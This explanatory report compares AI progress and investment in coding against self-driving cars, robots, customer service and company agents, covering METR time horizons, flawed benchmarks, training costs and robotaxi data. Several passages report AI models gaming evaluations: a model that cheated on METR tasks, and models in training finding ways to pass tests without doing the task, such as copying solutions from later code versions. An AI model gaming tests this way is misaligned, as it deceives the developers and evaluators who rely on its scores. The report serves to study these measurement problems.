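# Where heavy investment has bought slower AI progress than in coding: self-driving cars, general-purpose robots, customer service and company agents

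## Spending, progress and the comparison with coding

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced much faster in some kinds of work than in others. In coding, it went within a few years from completing a programmer's current line to finishing jobs that would take the programmer days. Progress has been slower in self-driving cars, general-purpose robots, customer service, and agents that do office work inside companies. These uses also had buyers waiting and drew very large investments, some of them long before coding did.

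A self-driving car uses cameras and other sensors to detect what is on the road, and it steers and brakes itself. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis, known as robotaxis. Tesla started by selling driver-assistance software that the car's owner has to supervise.

General-purpose robots are meant to do many physical jobs, such as folding laundry and unpacking boxes, unlike ordinary factory robots, which repeat one motion. Many developers give them a roughly human shape because homes and workplaces are built for human bodies.

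In customer service, AI answers questions about bills, returns and bookings by chat or phone. Older chatbots followed a script, but current ones run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text themselves. Some can also look up an order or issue a refund.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, with software tools or in the physical world, to reach a goal. Inside a company, an agent might match invoices to payments or compile a sales report from several databases. Coding agents run on the same models, so company agents are the closest of the four areas to coding.

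### Capability, deployment and return

"Progress" can mean capability (what a system can do under test conditions), deployment (how far organisations use it for real work without close supervision) or return (the financial gain an organisation attributes to it).

A retailer's new chatbot might answer 950 of 1,000 old customer questions correctly, so the retailer lets it handle every incoming chat alone. Capability is then good and deployment is complete, but the return can still be zero or negative. Some of the wrong answers promise refunds that the retailer has to pay, and many customers phone anyway to make sure, so the call centre stays as large as before. Comparing coding's test scores with customer service's profits therefore confuses capability with return, and the difference shouldn't be read as a gap in AI progress.

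### Where the money comes from

Investment in a domain can come from venture investors, parent companies or customers. Many robot makers fund their work by selling shares to venture investors, while Alphabet funded Waymo for years as its parent company. Customers invest by buying products. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that companies spent that amount on AI coding in 2026, in a market that barely existed two years earlier.

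Far larger sums go into general AI models, which serve every domain at once. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public. Nobody can say how much of that is for coding and how much is for customer service. Money raised is also not the same as money spent, since Anthropic still had $131 billion on hand. Adding the routes together also counts some dollars twice, because a bank's payment for a coding assistant becomes revenue that the developer can put into its next model.

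Customer service and company agents can use the same models as coding, so they benefit from the same spending. If they lag behind coding, a weaker model is an unlikely cause. Self-driving cars and robots have depended much more on separate investment, made at different times and for different purposes than the investment in coding.

### The coding yardstick

The best-known measure of coding ability is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated the task length, in human time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025, that was about 110 minutes. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier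 AI Models*, the figure measures how hard a task a model can manage, not how long it can work alone. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people.

To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t and the model's horizon is h, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the exponent is zero and p is one half. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average β on software tasks is roughly 0.6, which means that the odds of failure rise about 1.8 times with each doubling of task length. On that slope, the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is only about a fifth of its 50% horizon, and the 99% length is about a two-hundredth. METR does not report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks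 to measure them, so the last number is only arithmetic on the curve. Even so, one success in two is a lenient pass mark. A programmer can throw away a failed attempt, and a passenger in a car cannot.

By this measure, coding advanced faster than even close observers expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now a METR researcher, forecast a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. METR published its newest measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of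 Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 if they were left out, and more than 270 if they counted as successes. METR endorsed none of the three figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. No variation changed the doubling time by as much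 as 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

SWE-bench Verified, the main coding benchmark of 2025, fared worse. It consists of 500 real issues, mostly bugs, from open-source Python projects. A model receives the description and the old code and writes a change. Hidden tests then check that the change fixes the problem and breaks nothing else. Top scores rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. That month, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One test required a function with a specific name that the description never mentioned, so correct fixes without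 a function of that name failed.

Those faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that cannot guess what the tests require can score at most about 84%. Some models could rely on memory instead of guessing, because every leading model that OpenAI probed had met some of the problems or answers in training and could reproduce details of them. The test itself was a large part of why scores stalled near the top. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

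Most figures on deployment come from the companies themselves. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to an Anthropic filing reported by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The average engineer there contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, and engineers approved it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. Rojas (2026) reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents opened over 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, in September, up from 17% in March.

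Writing code is only part of the job, though. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

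Ramez Naam made the same point much more strongly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside the two companies. Naam extrapolated from benchmarks to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. OpenAI's own estimate for its internal tasks was about 12 minutes and Google's was about 9 minutes, so the extrapolated figure was 133 times the first and 177 times the second. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts a general index of benchmark scores into hours. But METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests do. AI coding has therefore improved very fast on tidy tasks with automatic scoring, and considerably less on ordinary work. Robotaxis and customer service systems do all their paid work under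 ordinary conditions, so a fair comparison has to judge coding on ordinary work too.

### Comparing gains across domains

Progress has no natural unit, so there is no definite way to say whether a domain's progress has been proportional to the money spent on it. This is true even within coding. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold gain. Comparing different domains is harder still, because there is no standard way to convert between an hour of programming, a mile of driving and a folded shirt.

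The evidence is enough to test the looser claim that similar or larger effort produced slower gains than in coding. This only requires knowing which domain improved faster and, roughly, which one took more money and work.

METR's 2025 cross-domain study came closest to measuring progress in these fields on a common scale. On tests of software and reasoning, horizons were doubling every two to six months, while the horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about 0.6 times a year. Over twelve months, a four-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by eight, and Tesla's rate multiplies it by about one and a half. On tests of computer use, where a model operates websites and desktop programs much as an office agent would, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software but growing at similar rates, which put them about two years behind. The slow growth in driving and the two-year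 lag in computer use therefore need different explanations.

METR warned that the individual estimates were noisy. Driving was the only domain in the study with data that didn't come from benchmarks, and METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work because they are nearly always cheap to run and score. Some of Tesla's apparent slowness may therefore come from comparing real driving with benchmarks. The study left out Waymo, robots and customer service.

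### How AI systems learn

Modern AI systems get most of their abilities through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, to improve its output. The most direct method is to learn from examples, such as text that people wrote or recordings of people driving. Each adjustment brings the model's output a little closer to the example. This method requires people to have already done the task and recorded it, and it works well where good examples are plentiful.

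In reinforcement learning, the model instead tries a task, a person or program scores the result, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Each attempt is called a trial, and checking whether it succeeded is called verification. Because the model isn't copying anyone, it can find solutions nobody showed it, but it can also find ways to get a high score without doing the task.

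This method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. METR's November tests included work of that sort, asking models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

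Developers can have self-driving cars and robots practise in simulation, using software that imitates a road or a kitchen. This is often faster than real time, and mistakes don't break anything. But the practice helps only to the extent that the simulation is accurate, and it is hard to simulate how a wet plate slips or a pedestrian hesitates. Coding agents largely avoid this problem because they practise and work in the same environment, a computer that runs code.

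## How money becomes capability, and where the process stalls

Reinforcement learning turns money into capability through a cycle of attempting a task, scoring the attempt, keeping it as data and updating the model. Money speeds up some of these steps much more than others.

### The training cycle

An attempt needs a task and a place to carry it out, which developers call an environment. This might be a folder of code or an imitation of a shopping website. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build environments, several of whom put the price of a single task between $200 and $2,000. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and a good replica of a complex product such as Slack, a workplace messaging program, can cost around $300,000. Money also buys the chips that run the model, so a richer developer can run more attempts at once. But money doesn't shorten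 delays outside the computer, such as the time bread takes to bake.

The grader that scores the attempt can be a program that compares the answer with a known one, a language model that applies written criteria, or a person. A developer can pay for more of any of these, but can't pay for a result that hasn't happened yet. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei (2025) gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

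Common training methods work by comparing several scored attempts at the same task, so the attempts are useless as data if they all fail or all succeed. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries, and a developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. As the model improves, more tasks become too easy, and the developer has to buy harder ones.

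Updating the model takes time as well as chips, because each update starts from the result of the one before. Extra chips let each update draw on more data, but the updates still have to run in sequence. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) therefore treats chips and time as separate resources. In its experiments, language models trained repeatedly on a limited supply of text, and the settings that gave the best final model could need too many successive updates to be practical under a deadline.

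### How many trials a budget buys

A simple formula puts these limits together. The number of judged trials, N, is

N = min( B/(c_t + c_v), M·T/d )

where B is the budget, c_t is the cost of a trial, c_v is the cost of judging it, M is the number of machines running in parallel, T is the time available and d is how long one trial takes. Whichever is smaller, the number the developer can afford or the number the machines can finish, is the number of trials.

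If each trial costs 1 cent, including judging, $1 million buys 100 million trials. At $5 each, it buys 200,000. Suppose each $5 trial takes ten minutes and the developer has 20 machines for 30 days. The machines finish 86,400 trials, which cost $432,000. The remaining $568,000 buys no more trials that month unless the developer spends some of it on more machines.

Adding machines often solves the problem, but only when trials are short compared with the time available. If a trial takes two months, even a thousand machines produce no results in 30 days, and the formula no longer applies because it would count unfinished trials. Slow results also limit how often the model can learn from its mistakes. If each round takes a week, a developer who waits for the results can complete at most 52 rounds a year, however many trials run at once.

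Checking an attempt can cost far more than making it. If an attempt costs 1 cent and a reviewer paid $60 an hour needs five minutes to check it, the total is $5.01, and making the attempt free would save only 1 cent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents an economic model in which safe automation requires both cheap output and a person who can check it affordably. The cost of checking rises steeply for tasks whose consequences take a long time to appear.

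### Diminishing returns

More trials usually reduce a system's errors, but each additional trial helps less than the last. Researchers often describe this with a power law:

error = k · N^(−a)

Here k depends on the task and the method, and a sets how quickly the error falls. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 10^(1/a) times as many trials, which is 100 times if a = 0.5 and 10,000 times if a = 0.25. A scaling law is a formula of this kind, fitted to measurements, whose input is data, model size or computation.

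*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) notes that in simple statistical models, error typically falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. Large neural networks learn more slowly. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models on larger and larger portions of datasets for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and found exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. For translation the exponent was about 0.13, so halving the error takes more than 200 times as much data.

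Better model designs lowered k in those experiments but left the exponent a about the same. Even so, if a = 0.25, a design that halves k reaches the same error with a sixteenth of the data. Hestness and colleagues also expected every curve to eventually flatten at an error that more data can't reduce, for instance because some examples are ambiguous.

Those experiments counted examples for the model to imitate. Trials in reinforcement learning may follow a different curve, but they do show diminishing returns. Microsoft AI (2026) reports "log-linear" gains for its MAI-Thinking-1 model over thousands of training steps, meaning the score rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of steps doubles. Waymo researchers have found a power law for driving too (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*).

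In the million-dollar illustration, a developer whose trials cost 1 cent can run 500 times as many as one whose trials cost $5. If both tasks have the same k and a = 0.25, the first developer's error would be slightly more than a fifth of the second's. The second developer would have to spend $500 million to match it.

These curves can also change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, gave the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The data show loss against release date, so they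 don't separate the effect of bigger budgets from that of better methods. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have badly underestimated progress in 2026. The measurements are all on code, so they aren't evidence of a similar change in driving or robotics.

### When one input runs short

A power law in N treats trials as the only thing that matters. Training needs several inputs at once, including computing power and suitable data, and these are complementary: more of one makes the other more useful. One simple way to write this is the harmonic form

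Y = 2 / (1/K + 1/D)

where Y is the result, K is spending and D is data, each set to 1 at the start. With D fixed at 1, raising K from 1 to 10 lifts Y from 1 to 1.8, and no sum lifts it past 2. If D doubles while K is 10, Y rises to 3.3. Data is the binding constraint here, meaning the input whose shortage sets the pace, so that more of any other input adds little.

Language models show the same pattern. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) starts from a standard formula for loss, which in slightly different letters is

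loss = E + A/P^α + C/D^β

where P is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text and the other letters are constants. A bigger model shrinks A/P^α but leaves C/D^β as it was. If D is fixed, the loss therefore has a floor that a larger model can't get below.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues estimated such a floor in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They noted that the computing power spent on pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by about 3%. They then limited themselves to 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and asked how good a model could get with unlimited computing power. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion adjustable values did worse than one with 600 million, because it fitted the training text too closely. Showing a model the same text again didn't solve the problem either. *Scaling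 Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had already found that a few repetitions do little harm, but that after many the loss stops improving.

Kim and colleagues got better results by changing the training method. They used much stronger weight decay, which discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely. Larger models then performed better again, and the loss fell towards an estimated floor of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the floor to 3.27. Their best combination of methods reached a loss that the usual method would need about five times as much data to match. Research can therefore partly make up for missing data, while adding computing power alone soon stops helping. The floors are extrapolated from small models, and much larger ones might behave differently.

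The harmonic form is probably too strict for some kinds of work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI systems have already roughly doubled the speed of AI research by adding labour, and that a shortage of computing power did not prevent this. In the harmonic form, if labour and computing power started out balanced, doubling the speed would take infinite labour. Davidson takes the observed speedup as evidence against the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow research later.

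### Paying for the missing data

The harmonic form holds data fixed, but a developer can also pay for new data. If K and D both rise to 10, so does Y. AI labs already do this on a large scale. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, counted more than 35 companies set up to sell environments and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of replica websites.

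Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that labs should spend more on each task. A lab might use $2,400 of computing power on a task over its lifetime, so buying a poor task for $100 to save money would waste most of that computing power. All three work at Mechanize, which builds such tasks, so they have an interest in high prices. But their argument follows from tasks and computing power being complementary inputs, and many of the prices in Barber and Denain's interviews are of the same order.

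Producing training data works well when developers can make realistic tasks cheaply and tell which ones are good. Language models can already write training environments, which cost an average of about $4 each in one project described in *The Training Grounds* (2026). But a lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many replica websites are too buggy to be useful. Others said that finding experts to write tasks wasn't especially hard, and that the main difficulty was managing them and checking their work as the number of tasks grew. For robots, people often also have to record examples by hand.

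Developers can also pay for better judges, or have AI build them. *Veritas* (2026) presents a system that writes automatic checks for tasks that have none. On all four benchmarks compared, its verdicts matched the official ones better than those of seven simpler systems. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the generated checks erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. Giving the system more information could also make the checks worse, because it added requirements that correct solutions didn't meet. The system's developers have not yet tested whether closer agreement with official verdicts improves training.

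Judges that accept failures can do more damage. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares the judges that come with several benchmarks of website use against a more carefully built one. If the careful judge is correct, the benchmarks' own judges passed more than 20% of failed attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts, and a judge passes all 5 along with a fifth of the 95 failures. The judge has approved 24 attempts, 19 of them failures, so training mostly reinforces things that didn't work. The harm is greatest on hard tasks, where the model rarely succeeds and accurate feedback matters most.

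Better judges may come to take less time to build. In the same work, an AI agent that started with no instructions from the human expert built a judge about 70% as good as the expert's in 5% of the time.

### Why coding is cheap to learn from

Coding already had much of the data that other fields have to make. Programmers had published large amounts of code, which models could learn to imitate before they were trained on tasks. Many projects also keep a full history of their changes, often with tests that the programmers wrote to check their work. A change that comes with tests can become a task like those in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, collects such tasks from project histories automatically.

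The developer often runs the attempt in a container, a packaged copy of the software and everything it needs. The model can delete files or break the program without lasting harm, because the next attempt starts from a fresh copy. The tests score the attempt without a human reviewer, and training then adjusts the model. In the formula, c_v is close to zero, d is short, and M depends mainly on how many chips the developer can get.

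The attempts themselves are no longer very cheap. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues expected a single attempt at an advanced coding task to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the price a customer would have paid for the same output, that comes to $7.50. A batch of 64 attempts costs $480, and using the task five times costs $2,400, the figure in their argument. By this estimate, a long coding attempt costs more than the $5 trials in the earlier illustration. Coding keeps its advantage because nearly all of the cost is computing power. The developer doesn't pay for a reviewer or repairs, and can spend extra money on more trials almost immediately.

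### How far verification explains the gap

Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, can take an hour to solve but only a moment to check. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

Wei calls a task "easy to verify" when people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, and a computer can check many at once. The check should also track real quality closely and show which of two solutions is better. People can sometimes make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics competition or a good set of tests for a program. Google's AlphaEvolve has used reliable checks to find new mathematical results. It proposes many solutions to a problem, scores them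 and builds on the best.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of those were easy to verify. But Wei also observes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would be unlikely to become popular. Benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks, so AI's record on them supports the law less than it seems to. The law also considers only how hard it is to check a result, not how hard it is to make another attempt. It is easy to see that a robot has dropped a glass, but before the robot can try again, someone has to sweep the floor and supply another glass.

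Progress also depends on what labs choose to work on. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* summarises a talk in which Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, made this point. He expects AI to automate almost everything eventually and thinks verifiability mainly affects which tasks come first. But he also says models are best at whatever labs put into their training, and gives the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as an example. Coding is both easy to verify and very useful to the labs themselves, so we can't tell from its rapid progress how much each factor contributed.

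Even in coding, the tests are often wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and software engineers put the share at 34.1%. Some tests required details that the task didn't state, a problem also found in SWE-bench Verified. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete programs. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified but withdrew the recommendation.

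The same faults matter in training, where a model can learn to pass the test without doing the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees called this their biggest concern about quality. In a coding environment, for example, a model may find the finished solution in a later version of the project and copy it. Developers can prevent this by removing the later versions. Good design is harder to test for, and one researcher pointed out that many programs can pass the same tests even though some are much better engineered.

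## Self-driving cars: what the money bought and why rare situations slowed it

Cars could drive themselves in demonstrations decades before any could work as a taxi. In 1986, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a converted van steering itself slowly around Pittsburgh. In 1995, one of their later vehicles steered for 98.2% of a 2,849-mile trip across the United States while people worked the pedals. Google began its own project in 2009, and Andrej Karpathy remembers taking a flawless ride around Palo Alto in one of its cars in about 2014. The project, now called Waymo, didn't open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

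### Spending and closures

The best-known figure for investment in the whole industry is $100 billion. It spread from an October 2022 article in Bloomberg Businessweek, "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere", which took the estimate from the consultancy McKinsey. Such totals usually add up announced deals across a broad field that includes trucks, sensors and driver assistance, so they are only a rough guide to development spending. When Intel bought Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, for $15.3 billion in 2017, the money went to Mobileye's shareholders rather than its engineers' budgets. The totals can also miss carmakers' internal research, which may never appear in a deal. In early 2020, the news site The Information estimated that 30 companies had spent about $16 billion on development, roughly half of it by Waymo, Cruise and Uber.

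Some of that money produced no lasting service. Ford and Volkswagen backed Argo AI, which shut down in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. General Motors put more than $10 billion into Cruise before it stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise was already carrying paying passengers in San Francisco without drivers when, in October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month.

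In February 2026, Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, as it announced in *Accelerating our global growth*. It had already raised about $11 billion in three rounds since 2020. The valuation reflects investors' hopes for future profit, so it is a poor measure of what Waymo has spent. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that Waymo also took out its first loan, for $5 billion, in October.

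Alphabet does not publish Waymo's profit or loss separately. It reports them as part of a division called Other Bets, which lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. The division lost $1.43 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. Other Bets includes other businesses, so these figures can't be used to calculate Waymo's loss per ride, but they give no sign that its expansion is paying for itself yet.

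### Robotaxis in late 2026

Hong counted 15 US cities with Waymo service by late October. Four of them opened in September, the last being Las Vegas (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024.

The size of the fleet is harder to establish. A recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo has added more since. Waymo doesn't publish the number of cars in each city, so Bloomberg has had to estimate it, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). About 300 of the cars in August were Ojais, which are newer and cheaper than the Jaguars that make up most of the fleet (ChinaTechNews, *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities*, 2026).

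The best public data come from California, where operators must report to the state's utilities commission. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, 50% more than in September 2025. At that pace, California alone would account for about 18 million rides a year, more than Waymo gave everywhere in 2025. But July and August were weak, and the third-quarter total was 3% below the second quarter's.

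Over the same quarter the cars drove 18% more miles without giving more rides, and 47.9% of all miles had no passenger, up from 41.1%. An average ride of 4.25 miles therefore took about 8.2 miles of driving, compared with about 6.7 the quarter before. Hubbard suggests possible reasons: Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, it may have been preparing new areas, or its cars may have been badly spread out while it was returning to freeways after a pause. The data aren't enough to tell which of these applied, but in any case miles driven and rides given have to be judged separately.

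Tesla is much further behind than its reputation might suggest. Elon Musk, its chief executive, predicted in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. In July 2026 the company reported 380,000 miles without a supervisor in the car (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). It announced one million miles on September 3 (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), and the total was close to two million by the end of that month (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). The total grew very fast, but from a low base, and Waymo's cars in California cover two million miles in less than a week.

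Tesla began using the Cybercab, which it designed as a robotaxi, for rides in Austin on September 3. The cars had eight crashes in the first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Tesla has 1.74 million active subscriptions to its driver-assistance software, but the miles those subscribers drive only show what the software can do with a person ready to correct it, which is a much easier standard than driving without one.

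Chinese companies run services on a similar scale to Waymo's, so neither the slow period nor the recent growth was limited to one company or country. Baidu's Apollo Go reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, about three times as many as a year earlier. Pony.ai, a smaller rival, had nearly 1,000 robotaxis in November 2025 and planned to have 3,000 by the end of 2026. It said its newest cars in Guangzhou already earned more than they cost to run, though this excludes research and other central costs.

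### From demonstration to product

Karpathy explains the long wait by counting nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that each further nine takes about the same amount of work. As a formula, if f is the share of attempts that fail and w is the work needed for one nine, then

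total work = w · log₁₀(1/f)

If each extra nine of reliability (90%, then 99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work, a demonstration that succeeds nine times in ten takes a fifth of the work of a product that may fail only once in 100,000 attempts. But to a passenger or an investor, a ride in the 90% car usually looks the same as a ride in the finished one. Karpathy guessed that his team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, with more still to go.

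This rule of thumb comes from one engineer's experience, and it is more optimistic than it sounds. Under the power law from the previous section, with an exponent of 0.25, cutting the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many trials, so a developer who only collected more of the same data would need vastly more work for each nine than for the last. For the work per nine to stay constant, engineers have to keep finding better methods, such as tracing a group of failures to its cause and fixing it.

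The number of nines also depends on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a failure. Waymo's cars in California stopped for help from a remote worker 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in the third quarter. If each stop is a failure, the cars succeeded on about 99.5% of miles, which is two nines. They also made about four such stops per 100 rides, which is only one nine if each ride is an attempt. If only serious crashes count as failures, the cars have many more nines, but it takes a great deal of driving to measure how many.

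### What a rare situation is

Odd events on the road can be common even if each kind is extremely rare. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, and a car meets each one on average once in 10 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would wait more than 800 years on average to meet a particular kind, but would meet an odd event of some kind every 10,000 miles on average. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, so on these assumptions they would have met about 3,300 odd events in three months.

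In Phoenix in December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes when a Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup too. The software detected the pickup but predicted the wrong path, because vehicles seldom travel in a direction they aren't facing. Every car in the fleet had the same flaw, which is why a second car could make the same mistake, but Waymo could also correct them all with one update.

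Waymo has found it harder to fix how its cars respond to school buses. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Some of these violations came after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, had already opened an investigation, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, which meant another software update. The violations continued, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry. Stopped school buses are a familiar sight but make up a tiny share of all driving, and a car that has learned to go around stopped vehicles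 has to learn that they are an exception.

Emergencies and roadworks are hard for driverless cars because people there change the rules on the spot. A firefighter may wave a car back from a hose, for example, and that instruction isn't on any map and may look different every time. San Francisco's fire department logged more than 50 cases of driverless cars getting in its way in the first eight months of 2023. That August, a Cruise car drove into a construction site and got stuck in wet concrete. Days later, another Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to a call, and the state asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

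Some rare situations also affect the whole fleet at once. When a power cut darkened much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dead traffic lights. The software correctly treated these as four-way stops, but it sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm. So many requests came in together that the answers were delayed, and cars blocked streets while they waited.

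### What more data does

If ordinary driving contains few of these events, it isn't obvious that collecting more of it will help. In their 2025 study at Waymo, Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours of driving, which their summary rounds up to 500,000, with trained human drivers at the wheel throughout. For each moment, a model received five seconds of movement by the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians nearby, along with the road layout and traffic lights, and had to predict the next eleven seconds. The team trained 84 models at seven levels of computing power, the highest more than 100 times the lowest. The best result at each level followed

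loss = L∞ + k · C^(−a)

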